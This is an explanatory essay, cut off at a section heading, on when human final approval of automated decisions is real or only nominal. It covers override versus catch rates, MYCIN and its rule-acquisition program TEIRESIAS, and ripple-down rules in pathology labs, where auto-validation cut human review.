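# Human final approval in decision systems, and when it becomes a formality

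## What it means for a person to have the last word

Many decision systems propose an action without carrying it out. A hospital program recommends a drug, and a doctor decides whether to prescribe it. An insurer's software marks a claim for refusal, and a doctor on the insurer's staff signs the refusal. A coding agent, a program that writes and runs software by itself, proposes a command, and a developer clicks "allow". The program does most of the work, but a person, called the supervisor, keeps final control, which is the power to decide the outcome after the system has made its proposal.

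Lawmakers and companies rely heavily on this arrangement. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports that many fields now treat human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. It also warns that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Whether supervisors have those means depends on details such as what they see, how long they have and what they may change. These details are easiest to examine in the oldest systems of this kind.

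### Rules, facts and a missing answer

The expert systems of the 1970s reasoned from facts and rules. A fact is a statement that the system treats as true, about one case or about the world. A rule is an if-then statement that the system uses to derive conclusions. The knowledge base stores both, and a separate program, the inference engine, applies the rules to the facts.

Imagine a pharmacy whose computer checks prescriptions with two rules:

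1. If a drug contains penicillin and a patient is allergic to penicillin, then the drug is unsafe for that patient.
2. If a drug is unsafe for a patient, and a doctor has prescribed it to that patient, and the pharmacy has not yet handed it over, then hold the prescription.

The computer has on file that Ann is allergic to penicillin, that her doctor has prescribed her Drug K, and that the pharmacy has not yet given it to her.

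The inference engine starts from the question of whether to hold Ann's prescription and works backwards. Rule 2 would answer it, and two of its three conditions match facts on file. Rule 1 can conclude the remaining condition, that Drug K is unsafe for Ann. Rule 1 requires Ann's allergy, which is on file, and that Drug K contains penicillin. No stored fact or rule can establish whether it does, so the computer asks the pharmacist, who confirms that it does. Rule 1 then yields "unsafe", Rule 2 yields "hold", and the computer shows the pharmacist a proposal to hold the prescription.

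Computer scientists call this search backward chaining. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* explains that MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections, worked the same way with about 500 rules. One rule was roughly that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a laboratory stain), rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 for the strength of belief in a statement. When the rules could not supply a missing fact, MYCIN asked the doctor, who could answer outright, answer with a stated degree of doubt, or type WHY to see the rule behind the question. If the doctor had no answer, MYCIN ignored the rule.

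The pharmacy computer stores the pharmacist's answer, and how widely it reuses that answer depends on what the answer was about. It will use "Ann is allergic to penicillin" again only when Ann comes back. But "Drug K contains penicillin" applies to every patient, so the computer will never ask about it again and will use the stored answer to propose a hold for the next allergic patient prescribed Drug K. This is convenient as long as the answer is right. Suppose the pharmacist had been in a hurry and clicked "no". Rule 1 would then never apply to Drug K. If 300 allergic patients brought in that prescription over the following years, that one click would have settled all 300 cases, because the computer would never propose a hold that somebody could question.

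### Two jobs under one name

People usually call the pharmacist a "human in the loop", meaning that nothing takes effect until a person approves it. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In the pharmacy, an on-the-loop system would hold prescriptions automatically and let the pharmacist release them from a screen.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons into three groups. In-the-loop weapons fire only on a human command, on-the-loop weapons fire under an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons fire with no human input. But the report counts an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the human makes no practical difference. It also quotes Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons but wrote that an operator who was "merely a rubber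 stamp" would not provide effective oversight.

Being "in the loop" also covers two different jobs, approving knowledge and approving decisions. The pharmacist did the first when she confirmed that Drug K contains penicillin, and she does the second when she approves the hold on Ann's prescription. MYCIN kept these jobs separate in its software. A doctor's answers went into one patient's record and did not change the rules. A specialist in infectious disease used a different part of the system to add, delete or change rules, and a changed rule then applied to every later patient who met its conditions.

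Later usage of "human in the loop" merged approving decisions with approving knowledge. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to three traditions. In aviation, the human is the operator who must prevent unintended harm, and in autonomous weapons, the human is the person who authorises a consequential action. Both approve decisions. In machine learning, the human is the user whose feedback developers can use for further training. That user is much closer to approving knowledge, since a correction made in one case may change how the system handles other people's cases.

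Approving rules and approving individual decisions go wrong in different ways. Someone who approves a rule can spend an afternoon on it and test it first. MYCIN's builders, for example, could rerun stored patient cases after a change and look for odd side effects. But the approver has no patient in front of them and has to imagine the cases in which the rule would go wrong. Someone who approves decisions has a real case to look at each time, but may have to review a great many. At one minute each, 1,000 prescriptions take nearly 17 hours, and the approver could make a mistake on any of them, though each mistake usually harms only one person.

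Reviewing a system's individual decisions and approving the facts and rules behind them are separate jobs, and doing one carefully does not replace doing the other. A pharmacist who carefully examines every hold the system proposes will still never see the holds it failed to propose because it relied on a false fact. Some approvals also create a rule while appearing to settle only one decision, as when a person clicks a button labeled "allow, and don't ask again."

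### The supervisor as a boss

It helps to think of the supervisor as a boss and the system as staff. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, compared an expert system to an organisation's policy or research staff, and the computers that carry out commands to its production or command staff. The supervisor oversees both, which involves planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, noticing when it has failed or finished, intervening or reprogramming it, and learning from experience. At the time, expert systems mostly advised on unhurried matters such as diagnosis, but Sheridan mentioned plans to use them in nuclear power plants, where operators work under time pressure with lives and money at risk.

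A boss can do more than say yes or no. Our pharmacist may approve the hold, or refuse it, perhaps because she can see that the allergy entry belongs to a different Ann. She may also amend it, holding the drug only until she has phoned the doctor. If the computer starts holding every prescription, she may stop it. She may also be able to rewrite it, by correcting the stored fact about Drug K or changing Rule 1. Gaube and colleagues draw a similar line between real-time oversight, as when a radiologist corrects one patient's report, and systemic oversight, as when a designer notices a drift across many reports and retrains the system. Supervisors in real workplaces often have only the first few of these powers. A supervisor who can refuse but cannot rewrite will keep getting the same error and must notice it each time to refuse it.

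A supervisor's powers are of little use without evidence about the case, time to read it, the competence to judge it, the authority to disagree, and some way for the disagreement to change the outcome. Having one of these does not make up for lacking another. A pharmacist who has an hour but sees only the word "hold" and a button lacks the evidence to judge the case, and a full patient record doesn't help if there are only four seconds to read it.

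Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, arrive at a slightly different list by asking when a person can actually reduce a risk. They name four conditions:

- causal power, so that some available action would avert the harm;
- epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the risk and about that action;
- self-control, which includes being able to keep one's attention on the job;
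- fitting intentions, or wanting to reduce the risk in the first place.

The discussion of causal power includes a warning about "pseudo-options", choices that only seem to make a difference. Examples are a stop button that doesn't work and a supervisor's objections in a workplace that ignores them by default.

Having the last word also requires fitting intentions, which a list of resources leaves out. A pharmacist whose employer ranks staff by prescriptions filled per hour may have the evidence, the skill and the formal right to object, and still have good reason not to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as a question of authority and says that overriding the system should not harm the careers of staff who work under a throughput target.

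Sterz and colleagues also conclude that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the result. On that view, a supervisor who had no time and no evidence is not really to blame for what they signed. This is probably too kind to someone who takes a job signing papers they know they cannot check, but it fits a junior employee who had no say in how the job works fairly well.

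### Control on paper

Control is nominal when it exists on paper but would not change the outcome in the cases where the system is wrong. Economists make a related distinction between formal and real authority. A pharmacist who approves 1,000 proposals out of 1,000 may be an excellent supervisor of a system that made no mistakes that month. Her control is real if she would have changed the outcome had the system made one.

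It is hard to check from the outside whether a supervisor has the last word in practice. The override rate, the share of all proposals that the supervisor changes or refuses, is the easiest measure to collect because a computer can log it automatically. But the measure that matters is the catch rate, the share of the system's wrong proposals that the supervisor stops. Either rate can be high while the other is close to zero.

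Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. Reviewer A overrides 15 of the wrong ones. Reviewer B also overrides 15 proposals, but picks them at random. Since 2% of the proposals are wrong, B's picks include 15 × 0.02 = 0.3 wrong ones on average.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 15 | 15 |
| Override rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Wrong proposals stopped | 15 of 20 | 0.3 of 20 |
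| Catch rate | 75% | 1.5% |
| Right proposals overturned | 0 | 14.7 |

A and B have the same override rate, but B will stop no wrong proposals in roughly three batches out of four. B is also worse than having no reviewer. If these are yes-or-no decisions, so that each override turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, the system alone would leave 20 wrong outcomes, A would leave 5, and B would leave about 34.

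B's catch rate equals B's override rate because B overrides at random. Anyone who does this will override errors and correct decisions at the same rate, however many errors there are. An override rate can therefore be used to judge the quality of review only when it is compared with a catch rate.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) uses signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people tell signal from noise, to separate two properties of a reviewer. Sensitivity, written d′, is here the ability to tell wrong proposals from right ones. The response criterion is the general readiness to give one answer over the other. B stops 1.5% of the wrong proposals and 1.5% of the right ones, so B's d′ is zero. B's boss could raise the override rate by demanding more overrides, but that would change the criterion and leave d′ at zero.

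A high override rate does not prove that supervision is good, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading correction rates together with reviews of individual cases. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), which calls control that is only a formality "fictional human oversight", recommends that organisations test reviewers' power directly, for instance by checking the quality of overrides and whether reviewers could change outcomes.

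Checking the quality of overrides would expose B at once, since nearly all of B's are mistaken. But a third reviewer who correctly overrode one wrong proposal and approved the other 19 would look good on the same check. To find missed errors, somebody has to recheck the approvals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes auditing a sample of them for rubber-stamping, and asking supervisors to write down a reason whether they agree or disagree. The sample has to be large, because an auditor would expect to find 0.5 errors among 100 of A's approvals and about 2 among 100 of B's, a difference that chance could easily hide. Planting proposals that the organisation already knows to be wrong avoids this problem, but it takes some of the supervisor's time and perhaps loses some goodwill.

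All of these checks assume that somebody can say which proposals were wrong. A laboratory can settle whether Drug K contains penicillin, but whether a decision about a loan or job applicant was fair is a different sort of question. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the standard for a correct outcome is unstable in an important class of oversight tasks. This makes it hard to show that a supervisor fell into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even against other evidence. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony appears to be the only workable way to prove it.

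## TEIRESIAS, an expert system that asked a doctor to approve each new rule

MYCIN's advice on infections could only be as good as its rules, which came from medical specialists who mostly could not program. A specialist would tell a programmer what to add, and the programmer would write it in LISP, MYCIN's programming language, rerun some old cases, and return to the specialist with whatever had gone wrong. MYCIN's builders recall in *Knowledge Engineering* that the slowness of this process was one of the key problems in building the system. In the mid-1970s Randall Davis, a researcher on the project, wrote a program to let the specialist teach MYCIN directly. He called it TEIRESIAS, after the blind seer in *Oedipus the King*.

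*Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) prints the log of a session from 18 December 1975 in which an expert adds a single rule, Rule 383. For this demonstration, Davis created the error himself by deleting an existing rule, and he seems to have played the doctor too, since the program addresses the expert as "Dr. Davis". But the log records everything the approver saw and typed, in five phases: finding the error, interpreting the new rule, correcting the interpretation, questioning the rule's content, and testing it.

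### Finding the missing rule

Patient 281 had bacteria in the blood, and MYCIN listed two likely identities, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert typed that *Pseudomonas* should not have been on the list and that *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a species of *Proteus* were missing. TEIRESIAS then let him choose whether to look for the cause himself, have the program guide the search, or leave the problem for later, in which case the program would send a note to a file that the project's programmers checked. He chose the guided search.

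The program began with *Pseudomonas* and displayed the rule that had produced that conclusion, Rule 184. Roughly, if an organism's category is unknown, and it is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, then there is weak evidence (a certainty factor of 0.3) that it is *Pseudomonas*. The expert replied that the rule was correct but should not have applied here, because MYCIN should have known that the category was Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

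MYCIN works backwards from a question to the rules that could answer it, so TEIRESIAS could trace a mistake back to rules in the same way. It looked up the rules that might have established the category and found two. Rule 116 required, among other things, that the gram stain be unknown, and Rule 50 required that the patient had caught the infection in hospital. Neither condition held for patient 281. The expert confirmed that both rules were correct and that neither should have applied, so a rule had to be missing.

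The questions were this narrow because Davis had worked out in advance how a MYCIN conclusion could go wrong. *Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980), his draft of a book chapter on the program, lists four possibilities: a rule applied but its conclusion was wrong, a rule applied when it should not have, a rule failed to apply when it should have, or nobody had written the necessary rule. At each step the expert had to approve what MYCIN had done or point to the fault. By the end he only had to supply a rule that would identify this organism's category from this patient's record, rather than explain what he knew about blood infections in general.

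### Reading the rule back

The expert typed his rule in English: if the patient's infection is primary bacteremia (a kind of blood infection) and the culture came from a normally sterile site, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that the category is Enterobacteriaceae.

TEIRESIAS translated the doctor's rule into LISP, translated the LISP back into English, and asked the doctor whether the result was right. This check is useful because the doctor reads the rule the computer will use, which may differ from the one he typed. The 1974 version of MYCIN already had a simple form of it.

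In this session the program's version of the rule differed a good deal from the expert's. His two conditions had become four, including one he had never written, that the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The program interpreted text word by word, and its dictionary linked "infection" to several medical attributes, including hospital infection, so one line of English produced two conditions. The expert answered "no" and opened an editor. He accepted the program's second attempt at the first condition and agreed to drop the one about hospitals. He then deleted the wrong line, noticed when he displayed the rule again, and restored it. After a few more commands the rule matched the one he had meant.

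If the doctor had carelessly approved the first version, the program would probably have caught the mistake, because one of TEIRESIAS's later checks looks for conditions that are false for the current patient, and patient 281 had not caught the infection in hospital. *Knowledge Acquisition I* gives the example of an expert who accidentally types that the site is *not* one of the sterile sites. The program responds with a message that the rule won't work for this patient and an offer to reopen it. But a misreading that was true of the patient would pass this check, and only an approver who read the rule carefully would catch it.

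### How the program questioned the expert

Once the expert was satisfied with the wording, the program compared the rule with its rule models, statistical summaries of the rules MYCIN already had. TEIRESIAS built a model for any topic with at least two rules. The model listed each attribute that appeared in the conditions of at least 30% of those rules. It also listed pairs of attributes where, when one appeared in a rule, the other appeared at least 80% of the time. TEIRESIAS weighted each pattern by the sum of the certainty factors of the rules behind it, so a pattern counted for more if it came from many rules or from strong ones.

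Davis had some evidence that such patterns reflected how doctors think. He gave three clinicians on the project a set of 300 rules and asked each to group the similar ones. They disagreed substantially about only six rules. He chose the percentages above because they gave similar results.

The expert's new rule mentioned the site of the culture and the type of infection. According to the model, rules about category that mentioned these also tended to mention the portal of entry, the route by which the bacteria had entered the body, so TEIRESIAS suggested adding a condition about it. The expert agreed, and the program filled in the gastrointestinal tract, the answer already on file for patient 281. TEIRESIAS then suggested adding a conclusion about the organism's identity, because most rules about category had one, but the expert refused.

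The expert had written a rule for every primary bacteremia with a culture from a sterile site, but once he accepted the program's suggestion, the rule covered only those in which the bacteria had come through the gut. *Knowledge Acquisition I* concedes that the suggestion was only a plausible guess and that the right condition might be broader.

The extra condition could also weaken the rule's conclusion in cases where the rule still applied. MYCIN treats a set of conditions as no more certain than the least certain of them, and doctors often have to guess at the portal of entry. In a sample consultation that van Melle prints, the doctor names the gut but rates his confidence at only 6, on what appears to be a ten-point scale. Such an answer would limit the combined certainty of Rule 383's three conditions to 0.6, even if the other two were certain.

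The support for the suggestion was also weaker than it sounded. TEIRESIAS showed the expert a message that "most rules" of this kind mentioned the portal of entry. The program's model came from six rules, and the portal pattern had a weight of 1.23. The only certainty factors among the six that add up to 1.23 are the 0.33 of Rule 116 and the 0.90 of Rule 95, so "most rules" seems to have meant two rules. Rule 116, as the program had displayed it earlier in the session, doesn't mention a portal of entry.

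The expert accepted the suggestion with little support and refused the much better supported one, which had a weight of 4.73, the sum of all six certainty factors. He may have had good medical reasons for both answers, but both prompts used the word "most" and gave him no numbers.

Rule models also affected how the program interpreted English. When a line of text had several possible readings, TEIRESIAS gave more weight to how well each fitted the existing patterns than to how strongly the words suggested it. Davis writes that the system therefore tends to "hear what it expects to hear", and that it may keep misreading new rules if the existing ones are a poor guide to them. It also could not tell a meaningful pattern from a coincidence.

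Approving a suggestion strengthened the pattern behind it, because the program recalculated its models after every change. Adding Rule 383, with its certainty factor of 0.8, would raise the weight of the portal pattern from 1.23 to 2.03. If the expert had refused the portal condition, at most two of the three rules that mentioned a culture site would have mentioned a portal. That is below the 80% threshold, so the program would have stopped suggesting the condition when he wrote later rules on this topic.

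The suggestions can still be useful, because an expert who is putting know-how into words for the first time can easily leave out a condition, and a program that can search every existing rule may detect the omission. The expert's refusal also shows that he could easily turn the program down. But when he approved the final rule, he was also approving a condition that he had not thought of himself and that the program had presented as normal practice.

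### Why one rule removed three errors

Before testing the rule, TEIRESIAS asked the expert to explain why he had added it. It stored his explanation with his name, the date and the patient's number. MYCIN's specialists had sometimes "looked in astonishment" at an old rule that seemed to make little sense, and nobody could tell whether it was a mistake or had a good reason behind it.

The program then reran the case, using the stored answers from the first consultation. MYCIN now listed *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*, as the expert had wanted. The one new rule had removed a wrong identity and added two missing ones, because two other rules depended on whether MYCIN had determined the category.

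| Rule | What it does | Before Rule 383 | After Rule 383 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 and 50 | Could establish the category | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| 383 | Establishes the category as Enterobacteriaceae | Missing | Applies |
| 184 | Suggests *Pseudomonas* if the category is unknown | Applies, giving a wrong identity | Does not apply |
| 84 | Uses the category to suggest *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* | Does not apply, so both are missing | Applies |

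TEIRESIAS asked the expert once more whether all the answers were correct, and went on to choose a treatment only after he typed "yes". By then he had seen how his rule affected a real diagnosis. But he could not learn from the rerun whether the portal condition belonged in the rule, because patient 281's bacteria had come through the gut and the result would have been the same with or without the condition.

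### What the approval could and could not catch

The expert in this session could change or refuse a rule as well as approve it, and he saw its effect before giving his final approval. He considered one rule at a time and had a particular patient's record to judge it by. He was running the case to challenge MYCIN, so presumably no treatment was waiting on his answer.

The doctor could also read the program's reasoning, a feature that came partly by luck from debugging. Edward Shortliffe, who wrote the original MYCIN, had added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that the team realised at its weekly meetings that an English version would help show doctors why MYCIN was asking a question, so it built a translator.

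The process starts when an expert notices a wrong diagnosis. If two errors cancel out and the diagnosis looks right, TEIRESIAS treats the reasoning as right too. *Knowledge Acquisition I* calls this assumption plausible but imperfect. A faulty rule could therefore survive many consultations because nobody had a reason to look at it.

The process was also laborious. The expert typed nearly 40 responses to add one rule, and interpreting the rule took 10 to 30 seconds of computing time. This session was longer than most because Davis picked an example to show many features. But he also admits that the program was inflexible and usually gave the expert no way to change an answer. Pathologists later maintained large rule bases in routine use with a simpler method called ripple-down rules.

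Davis staged the error by removing exactly one rule, so one rule was enough to repair the damage. This made the search easier than it would often be in practice. He thought that adding rules one at a time suited the later stages of building a knowledge base, when most of the rules are in place. Early on, whole areas of a subject may be missing, and the program may have too little to compare a new rule with.

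The hardest problem was the effect of a new rule on all the others. Suppose that every member of a bacterial family needs oxygen except one species. An expert might reasonably approve three rules:

1. If an organism belongs to the family, there is some evidence (0.4) that it is the exceptional species.
2. If it is the exceptional species, it definitely does not need oxygen.
3. If it belongs to the family, there is some evidence (0.2) that it needs oxygen.

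Each rule makes sense alone, but together they make membership of the family evidence both for and against needing oxygen. *Knowledge Acquisition I* uses a case like this to show how hard it is to define a contradiction when rules carry degrees of belief. The rules can coexist when those degrees are 0.4 and 0.2, but they eventually contradict each other if the values rise towards 1. Davis had no formula for the point at which that happens.

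MYCIN's builders had hoped that rules would be independent enough for an expert to write one without studying the rest. But *Knowledge Engineering* reports that some experts needed to see similar rules before they could judge how strong a new rule should be, and that they sometimes had to understand how MYCIN would use it. In retrospect, the builders thought they had underestimated how much an expert needs to know about the whole system.

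The MYCIN team had several safeguards against bad rules besides the approver's judgment. They kept a library of test cases, ran it overnight after a set of changes, and recorded any differences in MYCIN's advice. This could reveal side effects on other cases, which rerunning patient 281 could not. They also collected statistics on how often each rule applied, and found that some never did and that others occasionally applied in cases where they should not have. An expert who approved a rule in TEIRESIAS added it only to their own working copy of the knowledge base, and the project's experts had to agree before the shared version changed.

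### What became of TEIRESIAS and MYCIN

As of the 1980 draft, no experts had tested TEIRESIAS by using it. *Knowledge Engineering* later reported that the specialists working with the project never used the complete program routinely, though its builders considered the experiment highly successful because it showed that a specific case focuses an expert's attention. So there is no record of how many bad rules a busy doctor would have caught with it. The 1975 log mainly shows what a careful approver who knew the program well could do.

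MYCIN itself got a more serious test. An early study of its advice on blood infections gave encouraging results, but *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979) explains that they were hard to interpret because the study was not blind and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. In the blind 1979 study, according to the University of St Andrews' *Case Study*, eight judges assessed treatments for ten cases from MYCIN and from eight people, who ranged from Stanford medical faculty to a student. They found 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five faculty members and 30% for the student.

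These results reflect well on MYCIN's rules, but they also show how much depends on who approves them. Specialists rejected more than a third of the recommendations from the best performer in the study, so a rule that one specialist approves may well be one that another would refuse. TEIRESIAS recorded each rule's author, so colleagues could see whose judgment they were relying on, but it had no method for settling disagreements.

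Doctors never used MYCIN in routine practice, but not because it performed poorly. Some observers worried about who would be responsible if the program gave a wrong diagnosis, and the computing technology of the time was a bigger obstacle. MYCIN's influence came mainly through EMYCIN, a version without the medical knowledge, to which other developers could add their own rules. EMYCIN reused much of TEIRESIAS's code. Wyatt credits MYCIN's builders with encouraging the many experiments with expert systems in universities and companies in the early 1980s, by publishing what they had learned and making EMYCIN widely available.

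## Ripple-down rules, learned from pathologists' corrections

When a family doctor sends a blood sample to a laboratory, the report often adds a short comment to the numbers, and that comment can change the patient's treatment. *Ripple Down Rules*, a set of lecture slides from the University of New South Wales, includes a sample report for a patient whose cholesterol is still high on the drug Zocor. The comment suggests a higher dose, another test in four weeks and a check for thyroid trouble. A large laboratory issues tens of thousands of reports a month, and many need much the same comment, so a computer could save its pathologists a lot of typing.

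Adding one rule through TEIRESIAS took an expert nearly 40 typed responses. With ripple-down rules, an expert still teaches the system by correcting its mistake on a real case, but adding a rule takes about a minute, so a pathologist can do it while going through the day's reports. Pathologists at one large laboratory business wrote over 16,000 rules this way in routine use, and within five months they had stopped reading most of the reports.

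### How a correction becomes a rule

The pathologist has little to do at each step:

1. The system reads the test results and proposes a comment.
2. The pathologist accepts the comment or replaces it with the right one.
3. If she replaces it, she picks out something about this patient that justifies the different comment.
4. The system turns her choice into a new rule and attaches it as an exception to the rule that gave the wrong comment. It also stores the patient's case, which is now the new rule's "cornerstone case".

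Suppose a laboratory has a single rule about TSH, a hormone that usually rises when the thyroid gland is underactive. Under Rule 1, a high TSH produces a comment suggesting an underactive thyroid. The pathologist wrote the rule for Mr Adams, who had a high TSH and was taking no medicine.

Then Mrs Brown's results arrive. Her TSH is high too, so the system proposes the same comment. But Mrs Brown has taken thyroxine, the usual treatment for an underactive thyroid, for two years. Her doctor already knows the diagnosis, so a warning that the dose may be too low would be more useful. The pathologist changes the comment and picks "takes thyroxine" as the reason. A month later, the system comments that the dose may be too low for Mr Clark, who started thyroxine only a week earlier. TSH takes weeks to settle, so the pathologist corrects that comment as well.

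| Rule | Condition | Comment | Cornerstone case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSH is high | Suggests an underactive thyroid | Mr Adams, untreated |
| 2, an exception to 1 | Patient takes thyroxine | Dose may be too low | Mrs Brown, treated for two years |
| 3, an exception to 2 | Treatment began less than six weeks ago | Too early to judge the dose | Mr Clark, treated for one week |

For each new report, the system starts at Rule 1 and works down through the exceptions as long as their conditions hold. The comment comes from the last rule whose conditions are met. A patient with a high TSH who has taken thyroxine for three years meets the conditions of Rules 1 and 2 but not Rule 3, so the report gets the comment about the dose.

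Rule 3 can be short because the system reaches it only when Rules 1 and 2 both hold. Compton, Preston and colleagues, in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, report that rules in PEIRS, the first large system of this kind, averaged only one or two conditions. This also limits the damage from a bad exception, since a mistake in Rule 3 cannot affect anybody who isn't taking thyroxine. Richards (2009) explains in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* that in the pure form of the method, nobody deletes or changes a rule. Instead, people add exceptions to correct a faulty rule's mistakes.

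### What the cornerstone cases protect

When the pathologist corrects Mrs Brown's comment, she has to pick something that distinguishes Mrs Brown from Mr Adams. If both are over 60 and she picks "over 60", the new rule would also apply to Mr Adams and change a comment she has already accepted, so the system rejects it. She can pick "takes thyroxine", because Mrs Brown takes it and Mr Adams doesn't.

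"Female" would also pass the comparison. If a hurried pathologist chose it, every untreated woman with a high TSH would get a comment about the dose of a drug she had never taken. The comparison can show that a new rule would affect Mr Adams's case, but not that the rule makes no medical sense. Compton and colleagues acknowledge that a new rule may leave the cornerstone case unchanged and still cause errors in other cases that the system used to get right. They mention a suggestion by Brian Gaines, another researcher in the field, to store every case and check each new rule against all of them.

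Later versions of the method partly achieved this. They allow several comments on one report, so a new rule may affect many stored cases. Kang, Preston and Compton describe how the expert deals with these cases in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*. The system shows one stored case, and the expert picks a condition that separates it from the new one. The system then drops every stored case that the condition excludes and shows one of the rest, and the expert adds another condition. This repeats until the rule no longer affects any of the stored cases. The process could have been very slow with hundreds of stored cases, but Richards reports that experts usually produced a precise enough rule after seeing two or three.

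Kang and colleagues also replaced the human expert with a program that took its answers from another knowledge base, and they varied the program's skill. The least skilled version picked differences between cases at random. Its rules satisfied the cornerstone check, as the others' did, but it was the only version whose error rates were not comparable to those of a standard machine-learning program. The check therefore cannot replace an expert who knows which differences matter.

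If the pathologist does choose "female", the next untreated woman's report will carry an absurd comment. The pathologist can correct it with one more exception, but only if somebody reads that report. The New South Wales slides describe the philosophy of the method as assuming that there will always be errors and concentrating on fixing them one at a time without altering the rest of the system.

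### From GARVAN-ES1 to LabWizard

Ripple-down rules were developed because an older system, GARVAN-ES1, was hard to maintain. GARVAN-ES1 added comments to thyroid reports at the Garvan Institute in Sydney. It was one of the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use, according to Richards, and its developers maintained it from 1984 until at least 1989. In a conventional expert system, a new rule may interfere with any existing rule, so each addition takes longer as the system grows.

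While maintaining GARVAN-ES1, Compton and his colleagues noticed that experts asked to explain a conclusion justified it rather than describing how they had reached it, and that the justification depended on the context of the question. With ripple-down rules, the pathologist therefore only has to explain why a comment suits this patient better than the one the system proposed, without stating a general truth about thyroid disease.

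PEIRS followed around 1990. It went into routine use with about 200 rules, and an expert added the rest while the laboratory was using it, bringing the total to about 1,800 by the time Kang and colleagues described it. Programmers helped only with the initial data setup. The main limitation was that PEIRS could reach only one conclusion per case. A report on both thyroid and cholesterol tests may need two comments, so the researchers developed the version that allows several.

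Pacific Knowledge Systems turned that version into a product, LabWizard. By 2009, Richards estimated, it had processed about 30 million patient reports, and 14 laboratories had built about 100 knowledge bases with it. Adding a rule took a pathologist about a minute, even in a knowledge base with thousands of rules.

### Six million reports

The best evidence on how pathologists used LabWizard comes from *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2006), which followed one customer for 29 months. According to the New South Wales slides, which give the same totals as the paper, the customer was a very large private practice with laboratories across Australia and in Asia. Its pathologists had developed 20 knowledge bases, and the study covers seven of them.

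Over that period the seven knowledge bases interpreted 6,302,456 cases, and the pathologists added 16,558 rules. Writing the rules took 353 hours, an average of 77 seconds each. The pathologists edited less than 1.5% of the reports. The authors had a commercial interest in LabWizard, and Pacific Knowledge Systems logged the activity, so the figures come from the supplier and describe a satisfied customer. But the counts of cases, rules and hours came from the software's logs, and they are large enough to show that the method worked outside the research group.

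At first, a pathologist checked each report before it went out. The pathologists soon found this tedious, because a mature knowledge base is nearly always right and they had to read hundreds of correct comments to find an occasional bad one. The software let them choose comments they trusted, and reports with those comments then went to the doctor unchecked, which is called auto-validation. Reviewing a random sample of the unchecked reports was optional. Within five months, more than 80% of reports were going out unchecked.

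The pathologists knew the subject, had written the rules, and decided for themselves which comments no longer needed reading. No manager had set them an impossible quota. Their decision is hard to fault when a result is obviously normal. Writing three years later, Richards describes a LabWizard report as one that both a human expert and a machine expert have reviewed. But once auto-validation had taken hold at this laboratory, that was literally true of fewer than one report in five. For the rest, the human had reviewed the rule earlier, while looking at a different patient.

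### What the edit rate leaves out

Pathologists changed fewer than 1.5% of the reports, but that does not mean the rest were right, because a pathologist can edit a report only if she sees it. The New South Wales slides rightly include a question mark in "Error (?) rate", which they give as 0.2%, with 1.3% in brackets.

Knowledge base A, the busiest example in the study, interpreted 51,406 cases a month. 97% of its reports went out unchecked, and pathologists edited 0.13% of the total. This means they checked about 1,540 reports a month and edited about 67 of them. They therefore changed about 4% of the reports they checked, more than 30 times the published rate of 0.13%.

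Suppose 4% of A's reports had been wrong from the start, and pathologists caught every error they saw. The edit rate would have been 4% while they were checking every report. Once they stopped checking 97% of the reports, it would have fallen to about 0.13%, even though the comments had not improved.

The true error rate among the unchecked reports was probably well below 4%. Pathologists released the comments they trusted most without checking them and presumably kept back the difficult ones, so mistakes should have been more common in the reports they still read. Some edits may also have changed only the wording. But the edit rate cannot confirm that the error rate was low, because it would be 0.13% whether five or two thousand of the unchecked reports were wrong each month.

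Checking a random sample of the unchecked reports could show which of these possibilities is true. About 49,860 of A's reports went unchecked each month, so a 5% sample would contain about 2,490. The table assumes that the pathologist recognises every wrong report in the sample.

| Share of unchecked reports that are wrong | Wrong reports a month | Found in a 5% sample, on average |
|---|---|---|
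| 0.01% | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 499 | 25 |
| 4% | 1,994 | 100 |

If 0.1% of the reports were wrong, the sample would turn up two or three bad ones in a typical month and miss about 47 others. In about one month in twelve, it would turn up none. A laboratory would certainly notice an error rate of 4%, but it could not distinguish 0.1% from 0.2% on one month's sample. It could after a year, when it would expect to find about 30 errors at the lower rate and 60 at the higher.

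The sample would require people who had just been freed from much of their checking to read about 4,030 reports a month instead of 1,540. A busy laboratory may well leave an optional safeguard switched off if it more than doubles the tedious part of the job.

### Control over rules instead of reports

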